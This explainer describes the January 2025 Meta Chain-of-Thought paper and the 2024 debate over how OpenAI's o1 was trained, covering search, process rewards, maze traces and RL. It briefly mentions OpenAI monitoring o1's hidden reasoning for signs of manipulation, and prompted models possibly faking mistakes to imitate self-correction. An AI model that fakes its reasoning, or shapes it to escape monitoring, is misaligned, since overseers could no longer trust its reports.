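# Meta Chain-of-Thought: the January 2025 SynthLabs paper on reasoning in language models

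## OpenAI's o1 and the dispute over how it worked, 2024

Meta chain of thought, or Meta-CoT, is the exploration, checking and failed attempts that a written solution leaves out. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) coined the name in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* and argued that language models reason better when they write this work out. "System 2" is psychology's term for slow, deliberate thinking, as opposed to quick intuition.

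The Meta Chain-of-Thought paper appeared on 8 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o1, a language model that did far better at competition mathematics than its predecessors. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret. Outsiders tried to guess it throughout the autumn of 2024, and the paper is one of those guesses, worked out at length. Nearly all the guesses combine the same few techniques.

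### Next-token prediction and chain of thought

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training on a vast amount of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token that comes next. The algorithm tries to minimise the sum, over the text, of −log p(next token | all tokens so far). The penalty for each token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model with only this training is called a base model. To answer a question, it produces one token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

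Each of those tokens gets a roughly fixed amount of computation, however hard the question is. Xiang and colleagues show the trouble this causes with a piece of school algebra, to be worked out at x = π:

(x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x

The value is 1. The numerator factors into (x − 1)(x + 1)² and the denominator into x(x − 1)(x + 1), so the fraction reduces to (x + 1)/x, and subtracting 1/x leaves 1. This holds for every x except 0, 1 and −1, where the original expression divides by zero. GPT-4o and Claude, among the strongest models of the time, never got it right when they answered directly. When told to "think step by step", such models can write out the factoring and arrive at 1.

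These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought (CoT). Several explanations had been proposed for why they help, and Xiang and colleagues favour the computational one, in which each extra token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, so a long enough chain can in theory support an arbitrarily long calculation. They add that in practice the models of the time reliably solved only problems of limited complexity.

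### Sampling, voting, checking and searching

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell, gave a lecture with Daniel Ritter in late 2024 on how o1 might work. Their *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* introduces chain of thought with an arithmetic problem, which can also illustrate the other techniques. The problem asks how many fruits there are in four baskets. The first three each hold 9 apples, 15 oranges and 14 bananas, and the fourth holds two fewer of each fruit. In a correct chain, each of the first three baskets holds 9 + 15 + 14 = 38 fruits, so together they hold 3 × 38 = 114. The fourth holds 7 + 13 + 12 = 32, which brings the total to 146.

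Models pick tokens with some randomness, so repeated runs produce different chains. Suppose eight runs give the correct answer, 146, four times, 150 three times (the model subtracted two fruits from the fourth basket instead of two of each kind) and 114 once (it forgot the fourth basket). Majority voting returns the most common answer, which is 146. It doesn't need an answer key, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. If 150 had come up five times and 146 twice, the vote would have returned 150 even though two runs got the right answer.

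Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, regardless of which answer wins the vote. It can be surprisingly high for a weak model. A model that is right one time in twenty has a 96% chance of at least one correct answer in 64 independent tries.

Turning a high pass@k into a high score requires a verifier, which picks the correct answer out of the samples. The verifier can be an answer key, a test suite for code, or a trained model that scores solutions. Best-of-N means sampling N solutions and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer key makes no mistakes, but it exists only for questions whose answers are already known, so it helps in training but not on new questions. A trained verifier works on new questions but is sometimes wrong.

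Best-of-N also wastes computation. All eight chains add 9, 15 and 14 from scratch, and a chain that gets the fourth basket wrong still runs to the end. A process reward model (PRM) addresses this by scoring partial solutions. Its training scores can come from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a given starting point. If the model completes a chain twenty times from "3 × 38 = 114" and sixteen completions reach the correct answer, 146, the partial solution scores 0.8. A chain stopped after "the fourth basket holds 36" would probably score near zero. The PRM learns to predict these scores without running rollouts or seeing the answer.

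A program with such scores can abandon a bad chain early and go back to a promising earlier point. Xiang and colleagues note that these two moves are enough to build any tree search, in which each possible next step is a branch. In theory, independent sampling can reach any answer that tree search can, but tree search can get there with less computation. In one experiment they cite, tree search was nearly four times as efficient on a puzzle that involves making 24 from a few given numbers.

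None of this changes the model itself, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. It trains the model to imitate examples, such as the four-step solution above, with the same next-token objective as before. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, and training makes those that end in the correct answer, 146, more probable. RL needs a verifier but no worked solutions, so mathematics and programming are the natural places to use it.

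### What OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld

OpenAI released two early versions of o1, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, after weeks of rumours about a model codenamed "strawberry" (Willison, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, 12 September 2024). The main document on the training is OpenAI's post of the same date, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which describes the method very briefly. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale RL algorithm teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively, in "a highly data-efficient training process". Through RL, it said, o1 learns to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when the current one is failing.

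The post plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, against the compute used for RL and against the compute the model uses to answer. Accuracy rises in both plots, but the compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem. Majority voting over 64 samples raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to pick among 1,000 samples raised it to 93%.

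So OpenAI had a useful trained verifier in the autumn of 2024. It also used one in a programming contest, where a specially trained version of o1 could submit 50 programs per problem. Selecting the 50 with test cases and a learned scoring function earned 213 points, compared with an expected 156 for selecting at random. But the outsiders wanted to explain by far the largest jump on the AIME, from 12% to 74%, which came with a single chain of thought per problem and no selection among several.

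OpenAI did not name the RL algorithm, describe the training problems, or explain what scored the model's attempts. It did not disclose whether a search program had produced any of the training text, or how it had varied the compute on the second plot. It published a few of o1-preview's chains as examples but showed users only a model-written summary of each chain. One reason it gave was competitive advantage. Another was that it wanted to be able to monitor the raw chain for signs of problems such as manipulation, and so did not want to train the chain to look acceptable.

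The bet on RL compute has since proved right. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces SemiAnalysis's estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divided their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share for RL and other training after the base-model stage rose from 5% to 55%, while the share for base-model training fell from 67% to 7%.

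### Rush and Ritter's four candidates

There were obvious reasons to suspect that o1 used search. Noam Brown, one of the researchers on o1, had earlier built a superhuman poker program and had publicly regretted not working on search sooner. The blurb for Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* likened o1 to a merger of language models with the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program.

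Rush and Ritter drew on published research, conversations with experts and social-media rumour. They assumed that the finished o1 was a single model writing one coherent chain of thought, and that it had learned its behaviours rather than copied them from human experts. They listed four possible explanations, which they called "suspects", for how training had produced those behaviours.

The simplest explanation is guess and check, in which a model samples many chains of thought, trains on those that reach the right answer, and repeats the process. In the fruit example, the model would train only on its four correct chains. The method scales easily and had worked before. But Rush and Ritter saw no evidence that it teaches a model to correct itself or plan, and they considered it an inefficient way to search.

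With process rewards, a process reward model (PRM) scores intermediate steps to steer the chain of thought while the model is still writing it. Such scores were known to help, but o1 seemed to be a single model, so it would have to both write and judge its reasoning in the same chain. Rush and Ritter pointed to a possible trace of this in an o1 example, where the model works through the options on a reading question and breaks off to write, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm."

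The most ambitious suspect was search in the manner of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and shogi by playing itself. Here a search program finds solutions that the model would rarely find alone, the model and its guide train on the results, and the stronger pair searches again. The usual algorithm is Monte Carlo tree search. It walks down the tree of steps tried so far, samples about five possible next steps, takes one at random, completes the solution, and records success or failure at every step along the path. On later passes it prefers steps with a high value of

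w/N + α√(ln N′/N)

where w is the number of successes through that step, N the number of visits to it, N′ the number of visits to the step before it, and α a weight. The left-hand term favours steps that have worked and the right-hand term favours steps the program has hardly tried. Against this candidate Rush and Ritter set its complexity, the cost of keeping so many unfinished solutions open, and comments and rumours from OpenAI.

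In learning to correct, training starts with a failed chain of thought. A program searches for a continuation that repairs it, and the model trains on the whole sequence, including the mistake. One variant writes out an entire tree search, including dead ends, as a single stream of text. This training would produce one model that can backtrack on its own, which matched what people saw of o1. The method is complicated, and there was little evidence for it. The model may learn to ignore the failed part, or to repair the mistakes in its training examples but not its own.

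Opinions on the list differed. According to *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, Rush thought something with process rewards was most likely. The explainer rates learning to correct as unlikely, because Brown had described o1 as working out such behaviours "on its own". A commenter there warned against reading much into single sentences of a launch post, whose purpose is marketing. That warning seems right, and it applies equally to every candidate.

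### Lambert's case for one long chain

Nathan Lambert, who then worked on training open models at the Allen Institute for AI, changed his mind about o1 during the autumn. In September he wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that o1 "is doing an online search for the user" (*Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*). He also suspected that its training used process rewards. Rush's lecture prompted him to argue the opposite in a December post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*. According to that post, o1 is a single model that writes one long chain, and its training is RL on final outcomes, with no tree search or process rewards.

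OpenAI's second plot posed a problem for Lambert's account. It showed accuracy rising with the compute used to answer, which suggests that the amount of compute can be set directly, as in a search program that can explore more or fewer branches. Lambert showed how the same curve could appear without such a control, if someone ran the model many times on each exam question, grouped the answers by how many tokens they happened to use, and plotted each group's accuracy. He added that a fair comparison needs enough samples of every question, because otherwise the short group would fill up with easy questions and the long group with hard ones.

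He proposed basing the reward on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, code with unit tests, and instructions with explicit constraints. He had some evidence from Tülu 3, a model his team had trained with RL on checkable answers. When they left the training running well past the useful point, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in a chain, even though the training included no search program. He also doubted that AlphaZero's method would transfer to language, where it is unclear how a model could reliably produce one reasoning step at a time, branch, and have each branch checked.

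His argument was more qualified than its headline. He expected that when a chain ended in a wrong answer, OpenAI had another language model find the error and supply a next step to continue from. He conceded that this was "in spirit very close to process rewards", and added in a note that OpenAI might have used real process rewards to create early examples. The Tülu 3 observation shows that RL on outcomes can produce self-checking phrases, but not that the checking improved the answers.

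### The paper as an entry in the dispute

Xiang and colleagues took a position between tree search and Lambert's long chain. They suggest that OpenAI probably trained o1 on written-out examples of search, most likely before RL began, because ordinary written solutions leave the search out. They do not claim that o1 runs a tree search when it answers. A reader had sketched much the same idea in a comment under Lambert's December post, proposing that search be done during training and the results reworked into a single chain for the model to imitate.

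The paper lists its fourteen authors in random order, so Violet Xiang's name coming first does not reflect her contribution. Six list only SynthLabs as their affiliation, six list only Stanford, Rafael Rafailov lists both, and Charlie Snell is at UC Berkeley. Metz (2024) reported in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work* that SynthLabs grew out of a project at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, and launched in February 2024 with money from Microsoft's venture fund and a fund of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Its first business was software to keep AI systems acting as their owners intended. By December, its chief executive, Nathan Lile, one of the paper's authors, was describing it to McNulty (2024), in *Founders Feature*, as an open-science lab for the later stages of training, where he saw "system 2 thinking" emerging.

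The two sides knew each other well. Rush and Ritter had thanked Lambert, Rafailov, Snell and Kanishk Gandhi, another of the fourteen co-authors, for discussions. Xiang and colleagues thank Lambert and Rush for feedback, but they cite Lambert's December post as an example of a view they think unlikely, that continued RL alone explains the new reasoning models. One reason they give is that ordinary models had already gone through a good deal of RL on reasoning tasks but did not backtrack and check themselves the way o1 did.

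Both sides therefore accepted that o1 produces a single chain when answering and that RL played a large role in its training. They disagreed about whether a model needs to see examples of search before RL can make it good at searching. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about o1 to settle this, but two weeks after the paper appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it had trained a comparable model, R1.

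## The paper's main claim: written solutions leave out the search behind them

By late 2024 the best language models had trained on huge numbers of worked solutions. They could solve most of the easier problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, but still struggled with the harder ones. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how people write solutions. The written steps for an easy problem are the steps the solver took, but someone solving a hard problem first tries things and then writes up only what worked.

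### From the question to the written solution

Xiang and colleagues write the process behind a hard solution as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

The question is q, the steps of the written solution are s₁ to sₙ, and the final answer is a. The z's are K pieces of exploratory work that come before the written solution. They are "latent" thoughts because they do not appear in the data. The steps and the answer share a bracket because the solver writes them down together, already knowing how the solution ends.

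For ordinary chain of thought, the formula is

p(a | q) ∝ ∫ p(a | s₁, …, sₙ, q) × ∏ₜ p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁, q) dS

Here p(a | q) is the probability of the answer given the question, and ∝ means "proportional to". The product ∏ multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each given the question and the steps before it. The term before the product is the probability of the answer given the steps, and the integral adds up the results over every possible chain of steps, S. The formula describes the fruit-basket problem well, because someone who has just found that a basket holds 38 fruits can see that the next step is to multiply by three.

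For hard problems the formula becomes

p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | q) ∝ ∫ p(a, s₁, …, sₙ | z₁, …, z_K, q) × ∏ₜ p(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ

Now the exploratory thoughts (the z's) come one at a time, and the whole written solution follows from them. The sequence of z's is the Meta-CoT, and the integral sums over every possible exploration, Z.

The paper's main claim extends the older argument for chain of thought. Models do better when they write out steps before answering, because going straight from a question to its answer can take any amount of computation. Going straight to the steps can too, so models should do better if they first write out the exploration that leads to those steps.

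The formulas do not prove that a next-token predictor cannot write the solution directly. The probability of any text equals the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a left-to-right description always exists. The difficulty is how much computation those probabilities can require. The first line of a clever proof can be almost unpredictable to anyone who has not already found the proof.

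### A short proof that few contestants found

The paper's example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The problem starts with a finite set of points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one point rotates clockwise around it until it meets a second point, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. The question is whether the starting point and line can be chosen so that every point serves as the pivot infinitely often.

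One can, and the proof is short. Suppose the number of points is odd, and start with a line through one point that has equally many of the others on each side. When the pivot changes, the old pivot joins the side the new pivot left, so the two sides stay equal. In any direction, except the few in which a line joins two of the points, only one line through a point of the set splits the others equally. Every point has such a line in some direction, because rotating a line half a turn about the point swaps the counts on its two sides, so they must match somewhere in between. The windmill's line takes every direction within each half turn, so it passes through every point. The proof needs only a small change for an even number of points.

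The solution uses only school geometry, but its first step looks arbitrary unless the reader knows that the counts on the two sides never change. Xiang and colleagues give an even shorter version that omits this fact.

Meta Chain-of-Thought puts the number of contestants at more than 600, with only a handful of solutions to the windmill problem. The IMO's records list 563 contestants from 101 countries. According to the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, 22 of them got full marks on the windmill, compared with 170 on problem 5, which the organisers had meant to be about as hard. Problem 6 was harder, with only six perfect scores, but five of those six contestants missed the windmill. China's winning team scored 12 of 42 points on the windmill and a full 42 on four of the other five problems, according to the IMO's country results.

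Counting partial marks makes little difference. A British contestant wrote in the UK IMO Register's *IMO 2011* that anyone who proved a trivial fact about the windmill got a single "charity mark". In another report on the UK IMO Register, the problem's author recalled trying it beforehand on a few British IMO experts, none of whom solved it.

So the paper's contestant figure is inaccurate, but the example still works, because people with plenty of mathematical knowledge failed to find a proof only a few sentences long. Xiang and colleagues also claim that most contestants tried standard tools such as convex hulls (the outline around the outermost points), while the successful ones drew pictures and experimented. They give no source for this, and it can't be confirmed from the scores.

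They also note that the proof is widely available online, with little discussion of why the standard tools fail. The omission is a matter of degree, since 3Blue1Brown's explanation has a section headed "Trying things out", and the paper acknowledges that training text may contain limited amounts of Meta-CoT.

### Why the missing part might be search

Few people would dispute that solvers explore before they write. The claim that this exploration is a search rests on a second idea, that checking a solution is often much easier than producing one. For example, it is easy to check a factorisation by multiplying two large primes, but hard to find those primes from their product. When checking is easy, a sensible way to tackle a hard problem is to propose something, check it, and go back if it fails.

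Xiang and colleagues offer experimental evidence for such a gap. They do not try to prove that it exists in general, which would mean settling a central question of theoretical computer science. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on a large collection of written mathematics solutions, and tested it at intervals on 500 MATH problems. During training, its accuracy with a single answer rose from about 20% to about 40%. With four tries per problem, even the first checkpoint they tested scored above 40%. With 64 tries, the fully trained model solved close to 85%, and accuracy was still rising.

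The 85% figure depends on a perfect checker to pick out the right answer, which a user facing a new problem does not have. The paper's claim that the model outperforms many frontier models at this point is misleading because those models got one try each. Matching the answer key is also a weak test of reasoning, because a model with 64 tries has many chances to reach the right number through faulty reasoning.

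Majority voting needs no answer key, so the paper's result for it is fairer. After only 15% of the training, the model's majority vote over 64 samples beat the fully trained model's single answers. *HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how far voting falls short of pass@64, in a larger test of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Voting over 64 samples scored 66.3% on its benchmark of contest problems. *HARP* gives pass@64 as 85.7% in the main text and 80.8% in the appendix, so a perfect checker would have added at least 14 points.

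One objection is that with more training, a model might give the right answer on its first try. Xiang and colleagues concede that this seems to have happened with strong models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For harder domains, they cite Jones (2021), who found that extra search improved the play of AlphaZero-style board-game programs at every stage of training.

The paper's evidence from language models is more limited. Feng and colleagues (2024) applied tree search to an early Llama model on GSM8K, which raised accuracy from 41.4% to 51.9%. After a round of training on the results, the model scored 47.9% without search and 56.5% with it. The gain from search shrank slightly, from 10.5 points to 8.6, but two rounds are too few to tell whether it would have kept shrinking.

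### Search trees built with Gemini 1.5 Pro

Xiang and colleagues divide reasoning into states and actions. A state is the question plus the steps written so far, and an action adds one more step. A finished solution scores 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. Since several next steps are possible from any state, the states form a tree with the question at its root.

*Meta Chain-of-Thought* builds trees for a mathematics problem that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1-preview's reasoning. The blogger victorliu5296 also uses the problem to discuss o1 in *Learning to do math with LLMs*. Let n be an even positive integer and p a real polynomial of degree 2n with leading coefficient 1, such that p(1/k) = k² for k = ±1, ±2, …, ±n. The task is to find every other real x with p(1/x) = x².

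The trick is to multiply p(1/x) − x² by x²ⁿ, which gives a polynomial of degree 2n + 2. The numbers ±1 to ±n are 2n of its roots, which leaves two to find. There is no x²ⁿ⁺¹ term, so these two roots add up to zero. The first and last coefficients, −1 and 1, fix the product of the two roots at −1/(n!)², so the answer is x = ±1/n!.

Gemini 1.5 Pro solved this problem in 8 of 128 attempts, and no other ordinary frontier model solved it. Xiang and colleagues scored each partial solution by having Gemini complete it 128 times, so a score of 0.03125 means 4 successes. In one of the two trees, the score is 0.6875, or 88 successes, at the step showing that the missing roots are equal and opposite.

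The first tree came from Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising steps against untried ones. The program repeatedly backtracked, even from states that scored a perfect 1.0, and derived the same coefficient again and again. Xiang and colleagues blame the algorithm's bonus for rarely visited steps, but they did not test other settings because of the cost. Building one tree took up to half an hour and up to 20 million tokens, which cost about $100.

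Two details make this tree harder to interpret. The paper's appendix swaps the two visit counts in the bonus formula, which may be a misprint. As printed, the formula would reward steps that the program had already tried often. The scores in the trace also rise in increments of 1/32, which suggests 32 completions per step instead of the stated 128. If so, a score of 0.03125 in this tree means that one completion succeeded.

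The second tree came from best-first search, which the paper labels A* after the classic route-finding algorithm it loosely follows. The program keeps a list of partial solutions, takes the one with the highest score, has the model propose several next steps, scores each one, and adds them to the list. It stops when it finds an answer that matches the answer key. This search backtracked less than the first, and mostly around a few important steps. The difference could be luck, since the comparison uses only one tree from each method on one problem.

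A search trace lists the steps of such a tree in the order the program visited them, and it can serve as training text. The appendix opens with two traces on another problem, about how many ways 12 jurors can end up seated if the first one takes the next chair along. One of these includes Python code and seems to come from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The traces from both Gemini trees appear later in the appendix.

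The other jury trace shows a weakness of scoring by final answers. The correct count is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because the juror whose chair the first arrival took must sit elsewhere, and each of the other ten either gets the right chair or does not. The trace starts from 2¹¹ and halves it, on the false ground that 2¹¹ counts every arrangement twice, once in each direction round the table. A late step that defends the halving scores 0.95 because almost every completion from there ends in 1,024, and a model trained on this trace would learn a bad argument.

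### o1's results on harder problems

If o1 writes out a search, then on harder problems it should write more and its advantage over ordinary models should grow. Xiang and colleagues take their evidence from HARP, a benchmark of 4,780 short-answer problems from American contests, in six levels of difficulty. Yue and colleagues, who made the benchmark, tested o1-mini and o1-preview on it, but not the full o1. The table's last column gives the share of problems o1-preview did not finish. All figures are percentages.

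| Level | o1-mini | o1-preview | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | o1-preview unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80.9 | 75.8 | 70.6 | 58.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 56.4 | 45.3 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 67.6 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 34.1 | 20.9 |
| 5 | 52.8 | 40.1 | 19.3 | 35.5 | 42.6 |
| 6 | 41.1 | 21.8 | 9.6 | 38.1 | 64.0 |

o1-mini's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best of the ordinary models overall, grows from about 10 points at level 1 to between 30 and 34 at levels 4 to 6. The true lead is probably larger. Yue and colleagues cut the o1 models off at 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong, which hurt them most on the hardest problems. Llama 3.1 is the exception to the trend, and even beats o1-preview at level 6. Its solutions there often switch to the right answer without justification, so Yue and colleagues suspect that it had seen the problems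 in training.

On level 1 problems, the o1 models write about as much as human solvers do, but at higher levels they write far more. The other models stay close to human length at every level. Xiang and colleagues infer that ordinary models have learned to imitate written solutions, and that o1's extra text is closer to the work that produces those solutions.

Yue and colleagues found, though, that every model they tested writes more on harder problems, as people do. Only the size of the increase sets o1 apart. They also found that when ordinary models' answers hit the token limit, the answers were either repeating a phrase or listing cases endlessly. They could not check this for o1, because OpenAI hides its reasoning. Some of o1's extra tokens on hard problems may be no more useful than that. The accuracy figures suggest that much of the extra text helps, but a long, carefully checked calculation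 could help just as much as a search.

### Reading the traces of released models

The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. Xiang and colleagues compared successful traces from several reasoning models on the polynomial problem. They saw o1 take steps that did not follow from the previous ones, return to earlier points, and repeat the same derivation several times. This reminded them of their Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program jumps between branches and samples near-identical steps.

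The other models looked different. A preview of DeepSeek-R1, released in November 2024, wrote more smoothly and often stopped to evaluate its own work. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking backtracked less and tended to start over, and did so even after solving the problem correctly. QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also wrote several full solutions in a row.

The DeepSeek trace illustrates this behaviour. The model finds the key polynomial early but does not settle on it. It tries a substitution, considers interpolation and whether p is symmetric, and returns to the same polynomial several times. When it finally factors the polynomial, it inserts a minus sign because the leading coefficients have opposite signs, then rechecks its constant before answering. Some of the repetition may not be the model's, because at one point the printed trace breaks off mid-sentence and repeats the previous few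 lines word for word, which looks like a copying error.

Xiang and colleagues think such traces suggest that o1's training included examples of search, because a model's output tends to resemble its training data.

The traces are weak evidence for this. There is only one successful trace per model, all on the same problem, and OpenAI had picked o1's as a showcase. More importantly, backtracking supports the conclusion only if it is more likely in a model trained on examples of search than in one that was not. OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct itself and change approach, and Lambert's account of o1 predicts the same behaviour without any search examples. The base model may also have learned some of this behaviour from ordinary text, such as forum threads where people correct themselves.

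Xiang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek checks its work often because its training data included self-criticism, and that Gemini makes fresh starts because it was trained on revised solutions. If a different training method can explain each style, it is hard to think of a trace that would have counted against their idea, so the differences between the models are a weak test of it. A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they saw examples of search, and compare how well they solve new problems.

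## The paper's experiments and its proposed training method

Almost a year before the Meta Chain-of-Thought paper appeared, *Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) used mazes to compare models trained with and without examples of search. Xiang and colleagues build on such small-scale results to argue that one model can learn in-context search, which means searching within its own output without an outside program steering it.

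### Models trained on the log of a search program

In a maze, the A* algorithm keeps a list of cells it could visit next and always visits the one with the lowest sum of the steps taken from the start and the estimated steps left to the goal. The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. Lehnert and colleagues logged this process as text. The line "create 0 1 c1 c2" records that cell (0, 1) was added to the list, one step from the start and an estimated two from the goal. A "close" line records a visit. The full log, including dead ends, is a search trace, and the shortest path comes after it.

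They trained some models to write only the path and others to write the trace first. The models with traces usually did better, although their outputs were at least ten times as long. Even with a tenth of the training examples, they beat larger path-only models. Their lead grew with maze size, which Xiang and colleagues compare to o1's growing lead on harder contest problems. The maze-size result is a pass@64 score, which counts a maze as solved if any of 64 outputs contains a shortest path.

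Lehnert and colleagues then sampled many traces from a trained model, kept those that were shorter than the originals and still ended in an optimal solution, and trained the model on them. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the resulting model solved 93.7% of test puzzles with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A* program.

Kanishk Gandhi, later a co-author of the Meta-CoT paper, did similar work with colleagues in 2024 on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Xiang and colleagues report that a small model learned from written-out searches, and that RL then made it more accurate, reduced its arithmetic errors and shortened its searches. The final model performed only about as well as the search programs that produced its training text. Xiang and colleagues also found that the success rate of such a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens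 it uses, as in OpenAI's curve for o1.

### Traces from the wrong maze

None of this proves that the models benefit from searching. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do by keeping each maze's correct path but giving it the A* trace of a different maze. The traces had the right format but were unrelated to the problem.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. They later fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text, on 50,000 mazes. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a valid path, even if it wasn't the shortest.

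| Model | Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Loop-free | Loop-free | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Small | Loop-free | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Small | Random walls | Random walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Small | Random walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loop-free | Loop-free | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Loop-free | Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
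| Qwen3-8B | Loop-free | Caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

Small models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better, even though every trace the swapped-trace models wrote was invalid for the maze they were solving. RL widened the gap on loop-free mazes, where the swapped-trace model reached 99.5% accuracy and the correct-trace model 89.6%. On mazes with random walls, RL raised the correct-trace model's accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

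So the small models' gains can't come from following the search in the trace. The extra tokens may instead help by giving the network more rounds of computation, regardless of their content, which would fit the computational account of chain of thought. A regular format also seems to help. When Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and swapped traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the swapped share approached 100%.

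The Qwen results are different. Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent with the others because the swapped-trace model far outperforms the original Qwen model, which solved 1.3% of loop-free mazes. But training on paths alone worked better than training on swapped traces for four of the five maze types. Correct traces raised accuracy on long corridors from 78.2% to 99.3%, though they lowered it on caves. Qwen3-8B is much closer than the small models to what Xiang and colleagues have in mind, and the content of a trace does seem to matter for it at least some of the time.

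### Revisions, scores and prompts

Xiang and colleagues ran three experiments on MATH problems. In the first, they trained a model to revise its answers. Earlier work had used training examples with a fixed number of wrong solutions followed by a correct one. Xiang and colleagues instead varied the number of wrong solutions at random from zero to seven, so that the model could learn when to stop, and allowed it up to eight solutions at test time.

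The model averaged 2.45 attempts on the easiest problems and 5.84 on the hardest. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it had learned to explore more on harder problems. The extra attempts helped little, though, since the best run beat the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by only 2%. They attribute this to the small training set and a conflict with Llama's earlier RL. Ordinary SFT made the same model worse, so the experiment is weak evidence of how revision training would work on a base model.

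The second experiment tested process reward models (PRMs), which let a search program score steps without running rollouts. Xiang and colleagues trained PRMs on 500, 3,000 and 7,086 questions, using 16 rollouts to score each step in the training data. With more questions, the PRM predicted scores more accurately and picked better solutions from a batch, and a search guided by it found more correct answers with fewer tokens. Even the best PRM performed far worse than a perfect checker.

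This gap could also make search traces hard to learn from. A search program may abandon a step because nearly all of its rollouts failed, but the written trace doesn't record that reason. A model trained to imitate the trace must then predict where the program would backtrack without that information. Xiang and colleagues raise this problem and suggest adding written self-evaluation to the traces.

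In the third experiment, they tried to get the same behaviour by prompting alone. Under plain prompts, models admitted an error or uncertainty in fewer than 0.5% of solutions. The most elaborate prompt included instructions to make up to six attempts and to check any confident answer again. It raised the figure to 25.67% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only to 1–4% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The elaborate prompt did not consistently improve accuracy, and on the easiest problems it often more than doubled the tokens for the same score. Answers that included self-correction were more likely to be wrong, although this may only be because models correct themselves more often on problems they can't solve. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the models were copying a style, perhaps even faking mistakes. If so, the backtracking in o1's traces is weaker evidence of useful search than it looks.

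### Search traces first, then reinforcement learning

Since prompting did not work, the proposed method starts with supervised fine-tuning. A search program produces traces, and the model trains on those that end in a verified solution. Xiang and colleagues list several variants. One trains the model on the whole trace. Another leaves the dead ends in the text but does not train the model to produce them, because that might teach it to make more mistakes. They expect the choice of variant to matter less than the reinforcement learning that follows.

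RL is necessary, in their view, because SFT teaches a model to recover from mistakes in its training examples, which may differ from the mistakes it makes itself. They cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who saw a model get better at correcting the former and worse at correcting the latter as training went on. In RL the model practises on its own attempts. The goal is to choose the model's parameters, θ, to maximise

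E[ r(S, q) − β Σₜ D_KL( π_θ(zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, q) ‖ π_ref(zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ, q) ) ]

E is an average over problems q from the training set and over the model's attempts at them. Each attempt consists of an exploration Z, made up of steps z, and a solution S. The reward r(S, q) is 1 if the solution is correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the exploration was sensible.

The rest is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model after SFT. π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to the next step, given the exploration so far, Zₜ. D_KL measures how far apart these probabilities are and is zero when they match. For example, if the reference model gives two possible next steps probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and the current model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, then D_KL is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6), or about 0.33. The sum adds up D_KL over all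 steps, and β sets the penalty's weight.

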